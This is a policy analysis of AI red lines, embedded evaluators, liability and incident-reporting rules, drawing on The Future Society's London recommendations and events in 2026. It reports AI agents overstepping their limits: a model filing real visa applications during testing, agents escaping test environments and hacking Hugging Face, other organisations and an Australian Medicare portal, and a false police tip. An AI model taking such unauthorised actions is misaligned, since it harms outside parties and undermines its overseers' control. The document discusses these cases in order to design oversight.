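The Future Society calls trade secrecy a structural barrier to contesting AI decisions but offers no direct response to it. Licensed verifiers could solve part of the problem by examining confidential material without publishing it, but they would not help someone who has lost an asylum case on an AI system's advice and needs to know why. The 2022 manifesto was more direct, putting the public interest ahead of companies' intellectual property claims.

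National security exemptions are an even harder problem. Participants expected governments and companies to justify them by citing the race with China, and The Future Society offers no answer. A broad exemption would make the red lines on weapons largely ineffective.

### What companies have accepted

Two companies have since agreed to let in outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,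 though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Any serious verifier would need this kind of access, and the agreements show that companies can grant it without giving up their secrets. The agreements otherwise fall well short of the London proposal. The companies chose the evaluators, whereas bank examiners work for an authority that can give the bank orders. No government set the standard, and no company loses its licence after an unfavourable finding.

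Anthropic's draft US bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would not close that gap. Evaluators would need no licence, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A slow licensing process might exclude some of the few organisations that can do this work, but licensing would let the government withdraw a careless evaluator's licence. The draft also reverses the burden of proof in the London proposal, which requires a developer to pass an evaluation before release.

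Despite their distrust of self-reporting, the London participants wanted regulators to hold companies to their own voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The two positions are compatible because a regulator can enforce a promise without trusting the company to keep it, and a company can hardly call its own limit unreasonable. But companies write these policies and can revise them, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have done. If regulators enforced only what each company had promised, they would reward the company that promised least. Such policies can therefore supplement a legal minimum but cannot replace one.

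### Existing law before a new treaty

The ultimate aim of the Global Call is a binding treaty. Most of the London participants preferred to start with existing law, because governments competing over AI and worried about their economies tend to avoid binding limits. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, they also preferred existing law because treaties already prohibit much of the conduct and a new text might be weaker. Several participants suggested asking international courts to interpret those treaties as covering AI. Such a ruling would bind states but not companies, so governments would still have to pass and enforce domestic rules.

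A country can set procurement rules without any other country's consent. A ministry can refuse to buy a system that has not passed an independent test, although this affects only companies that want its business. Model laws can cover more companies. UNCITRAL, the UN commission that drafts commercial law, could write a template for parliaments to adapt. Similar laws in many countries would make it harder for a company to avoid the rules by moving, but each parliament could drop the strict parts of the template.

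### What the 2026 meetings delivered

The Future Society listed several meetings in 2026 at which governments could advance red lines. The earliest was the AI Impact Summit in India in February, where the organisers of the Global Call hoped states would endorse an initial set. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations supported the summit's declaration. It contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reported Amnesty International's complaint that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable regulation.

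The G7 summit in Évian in June came closer to the London proposals on verification than on prohibitions. According to Bitter (2026) in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, leaders agreed to share data, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. Euronews (2026) reported that a separate declaration on children's safety online drew attention to chatbots and synthetic abuse material. The G7's main economic text, *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), asked finance ministers and cyber experts to continue discussing the most advanced models but contained no prohibitions.

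Days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, citing national security. Evidently a government can stop a model without an agreed red line, but other countries then depend on that government's judgement.

In July, delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, according to IISD, an institute that reports on UN negotiations. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) had also called for clear prohibitions on systems that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. The co-chairs found emerging agreement in four areas, but these are broad aims rather than prohibitions. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises them as AI's promise and its wider effects, unequal access, human rights (especially the protection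 of children), and international cooperation. The next Dialogue is in May 2027, after the Global Call's deadline.

The G20 summit will take place in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, the United States, as host, has pressed members not to create new institutions for governing AI, while Canada has signalled that it wants more emphasis on public trust and safety.

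In September, G20 ministers issued *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which favour applying existing rules for each sector, limiting new regulation to gaps, and considering the drawbacks of delayed adoption. The London participants also preferred existing law, but they wanted to use it to impose new prohibitions, whereas the ministers want to use it to avoid most new rules. Leaders could still go further than their ministers at the Miami summit, which ends sixteen days before the Global Call's deadline, but an agreement on red lines there looks unlikely.

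## Incidents, liability and regulators' capacity: the 2025 recommendations on preparedness

Prohibitions and tests before release will not catch every danger. The second closed session in London discussed how governments and companies could prepare to notice harm caused by AI systems, stop it from spreading and compensate the people it hurt. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* sets out the results, which include compulsory reports of severe incidents, clearer liability and more capable regulators.

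### What counts as an incident

Participants identified three disagreements about the definition of an incident. Some definitions require proven damage to health, property or rights, while others include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Some cover only accidents and malfunctions, while others include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended. Definitions also differ on whether an incident has to be a single event or can be a diffuse effect on society.

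A near miss occurred in 2026, when Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy did not load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications there, none of which the department processed, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. An example of misuse would be a criminal cloning a finance director's voice and persuading a clerk to transfer 2 million euros. An example of a diffuse effect would be banks across a country adopting AI and cutting thousands of jobs. The four definitions that The Future Society lists treat these cases very differently.

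| Definition | Visa applications | Voice-cloning fraud | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI directly or indirectly causes harm (an "incident") or plausibly could (a "hazard") | Hazard | Incident | Unsettled |
| AI Incident Database, a public collection: alleged harm or near harm | Incident, if harm was close | Incident | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident": death, serious damage, disrupted infrastructure or infringed rights | No | Only if the loss counts as serious | Probably not |
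| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident": a single episode of severe harm | No | No | No |

The OECD's public monitor, which uses software to label news reports, applies the OECD definition inconsistently to job losses. The software classed about 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas, linked to outsourcing and AI, as an incident that violated labour rights, but it classed AI-related job cuts at banks as only a hazard.

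The Future Society recommends a broad legal definition based on harm, with duties that increase with severity. Companies would have to report severe incidents immediately and could report near misses through voluntary channels. Under these rules, the visa applications would merit a voluntary report, and the fraud might require a compulsory one, depending on the severity threshold. Incident reporting suits job losses less well. Reports are useful mainly because they help engineers trace and repair failures, but a bank that replaces staff with working software has nothing to repair. Employment statistics would probably track job losses better.

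The voluntary channel is the weak part of this plan because a company has little to gain from reporting its own near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents become inevitable over time in complex systems. If so, near misses are valuable because regulators can learn from them before anyone is harmed. Severity also depends partly on luck, and the same error on a different government website might have done real damage.

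Late detection is another problem. Incidents mostly come to light through journalists, social media and lawsuits. Hoefer recounts that another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company did not detect until late September. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened that delay. To detect incidents sooner, The Future Society wants legislators to require monitoring after release, including tracking of real-world performance and automated reporting channels. It also recommends that regulators classify each incident by the system's goal, its technical design and how it failed, so that they can compare causes across cases.

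### Who pays when nobody was careless

An AI product usually passes along a value chain in which a developer trains a model, an integrator builds a product on it, and a deployer puts the product to use. The developer understands the model but rarely sees the harm it causes. The deployer does see that harm, but can't see how the model works. Confidentiality clauses often stop them from sharing what they know, so each can plausibly blame another.

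In most countries, the victim has to prove that a particular party was careless. In a hypothetical case, a developer's model misreads the dose in one prescription in 10,000, and its documentation warns of occasional mistakes with numbers. An integrator builds a pharmacy program on the model and tests it on 2,000 prescriptions without finding an error. A test of that size would miss the fault about 82 per cent of the time. A pharmacy chain uses the program for a million prescriptions a year, and it misreads about 100 of them. The chain's staff follow the manual and check the prescriptions that the program marks as doubtful. The program reads 0.5 milligrams as 5 without marking the prescription, and a patient suffers lasting harm and loses 200,000 euros in earnings.

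If liability depends on fault, the patient could easily get no compensation, because the developer gave a warning, the integrator ran a test and the pharmacy followed the manual. A court might decide that a test on 2,000 prescriptions was too small, but the patient would need access to records the companies consider confidential and an expert to argue the point.

Under strict liability, the patient has to prove that the program caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the law makes the pharmacy liable, the pharmacy pays the 200,000 euros and can try to recover some of it from its suppliers. If the law makes all three companies jointly liable, the patient can claim the full sum from any of them, and the companies divide the cost later. The choice also affects safety, because a pharmacy that expects to pay may add a second human check, but only the developer can repair the model.

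The Future Society leaves this choice open. It recommends that legislators set minimum duties for each role in the chain and consider strict liability for serious incidents where fault is impractical to prove. Minimum duties might be enough in many cases. If the law had required the integrator to test 50,000 prescriptions, the test would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of revealing the fault, and a victim could prove a skipped test more easily than general carelessness. Strict liability makes careful companies pay as well as careless ones, and a small integrator that cannot get insurance might withdraw a product that prevents more errors than it causes.

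The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Because it still required someone to be at fault, it would not have solved the patient's problem. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and The Future Society says this left the underlying problem unresolved.

This is a little too pessimistic, because the EU also revised its directive on defective products in 2024. The revised directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. As adopted, it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would still have to show that the program was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that is debatable if the program is right 9,999 times in 10,000.

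The AI Act addresses one way of avoiding responsibility by imposing the original provider's duties on any company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system or puts its own name on it. But integrators often lack the technical knowledge to tell whether their changes count as substantial.

Fault is even harder to prove when a system acts by itself. American anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that when an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to, there is no clear culprit.

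### Liability and candid reporting

The Future Society also wants companies to share information about incidents without exposing themselves to legal action. This seems at first to conflict with strict liability. A candid report may reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer warns that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use all of it.

Under strict liability, the victim no longer has to prove carelessness, so what the engineers knew matters less for compensation. A statement that the program caused the harm matters more, because it settles most of the case. A company might therefore explain a well-known accident more openly but try harder to hide one that nobody has traced to it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's template for incident reports makes clear that a report is not an admission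 of wrongdoing, but this does little to reassure a company that is liable without having done wrong.

Two of the London recommendations aim to encourage the sharing of incident information. Governments would create safe harbours from competition law, so that rival companies could discuss incidents without being accused of collusion. They would also set up information-sharing centres like those in cybersecurity, which collect reports from companies and governments and pass them on in anonymous or aggregated form. But a safe harbour from competition law would not stop the injured patient from suing, and anonymity ends if a court orders the company to produce the original report.

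American aviation law handles this better by barring courts from admitting the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident's probable cause in a damages suit, while letting victims prove the same facts by other means. A similar rule for AI would let a government adopt both strict liability and protected reporting. Near misses are less of a problem because they leave no victim to compensate, although a record of ignored warnings could still hurt a company after a later accident.

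### Expertise without powers, and powers without expertise

Reports achieve little unless someone can understand and act on them. National AI safety institutes have much of the technical knowledge, but governments designed them to give technical support. They depend on companies' voluntary cooperation for early access to models and could lose that cooperation if they started issuing fines. Regulators can issue fines but often lack staff who understand the models.

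The Future Society recommends that regulators hire specialists, use outside advisers and set up formal links with the institutes, while keeping responsibility for enforcement. Hiring is the more reliable option if governments can compete with AI companies' salaries. The formal links might make companies less willing to give the institutes access, because they would expect the findings to be passed to a regulator. A legal right of access for the institutes would avoid this problem.

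The EU's AI Office comes closer to combining the two functions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers the Office has over the makers of general-purpose models, beginning with the power to demand documents. The Office can fine companies that fail to answer or give misleading information.

Many companies have never tested their emergency plans. Few have updated them for AI, according to Hengesbaugh (2026) in *Thought for the week*. The London recommendations would require major developers and deployers to show, before releasing a high-risk system, that they can respond to an incident, and to hold regular drills. Governments would also define in advance who takes charge in an emergency and which events activate special powers.

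Other proposals come from older industries. Leading AI companies would adopt major accident prevention policies, which name specific catastrophic scenarios and describe the safety system meant to prevent each one. They would also install automatic shut-off triggers, similar to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. But a trigger can respond only to what it measures. One that shut off the pharmacy program when staff corrected too many doses would miss the errors that staff do not notice, which are the fatal kind. An easier proposal is to add standard codes for AI to the forms that hospitals and other bodies already file.

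Investigators also need to know where a system is in use. A public register of high-stakes deployments, listing the developer, the deployer, known limitations and later modifications, would help them find every other pharmacy with the same program. For the most powerful models, The Future Society recommends that companies also record internal use and give regulators confidential access to the records, since dangerous behaviour may appear first during internal use. The visa applications, for example, happened during testing.

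Employees may know about such behaviour before any regulator does. The recommendations would protect employees who report harms that have not yet happened, and void non-disclosure agreements that prevent reports to the authorities. These measures would not necessarily protect an employee who took concerns to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is not a public authority. Companies would also provide a way to raise concerns outside the management chain.

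### Precaution or reaction

Participants disagreed about how much of this companies should have to do before anything goes wrong. Supporters of precaution stressed that some harms are irreversible and that AI could quickly cause damage on a large scale. Supporters of a reactive approach found advance requirements burdensome and speculative, and expected critics to attack them as overreach. They wanted to build capacity gradually, as evidence of real incidents accumulates.

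*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) outlines a precautionary system. Before releasing a model, a company writes a case for why the model does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in that case is an incident, and the company must notify the government within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if the company had claimed that its model could not leave a test environment, it would have to report an escape even if nobody was harmed. However, a company that makes vague claims would have less to report.

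The reactive approach is reasonable for small, repairable harms, where experience is a better guide than guesswork. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because the first evidence may be the catastrophe itself. It also needs some preparation. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, find that rules made in response to a crisis work best when institutions and monitoring already exist. A duty to list plausible incidents is a small burden in return for that preparation. The stronger demand, that companies prove their readiness before releasing any high-risk system, is more open to the complaint about burdens, especially from small firms.

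### Reporting rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the scope of this duty is uncertain. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, which judged the information insufficient and sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had broken into three other organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such tests, because it exempts research.

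Legal opinion is also divided on whether the hack was serious enough to require a report. Fischer and Presta doubt it, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but its guidance is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the hack, but that similar incidents in future might not have to be reported. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems. The London participants had described such uncertainty about definitions less than a year earlier.

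A separate EU reporting duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission expected it to apply from August 2026, but legislators have since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

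In the United States, California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will set a limit of 72 hours. All three laws use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met it. They also find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such an escape, although a White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately.

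Voluntary federal guidance issued in October 2026 is broader. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. Hoefer explains that it also defines near misses and gives companies a channel for reporting them. This is close to the London proposal for near misses, but there is no federal equivalent of that proposal's compulsory half. The Future Society was also calling for a national incident database in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

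These rules mostly concern a few large developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that extends beyond them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never learn of an attack, so requiring it to report the incidents it discovers would not help.

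Internationally, the OECD published a common reporting framework in early 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes it as a step towards reports that countries can exchange and as support for both compulsory and voluntary systems. The framework does not require companies to report. Most London participants favoured common practices across borders, but some doubted that countries with different resources and attitudes to risk would accept a single standard. The recommendations therefore call for national systems that can work together without being identical.

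The Future Society developed this idea in a May 2026 report that proposes six pillars of shared infrastructure, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026). In two articles that October, The Future Society said governments need both the ability to detect and respond to incidents at home and dedicated channels for warning other countries. Such a channel could have helped Australia that year, when one of OpenAI's agents breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. The company waited a month to tell the government and then, Fischer and Presta report, emailed a general public inbox.
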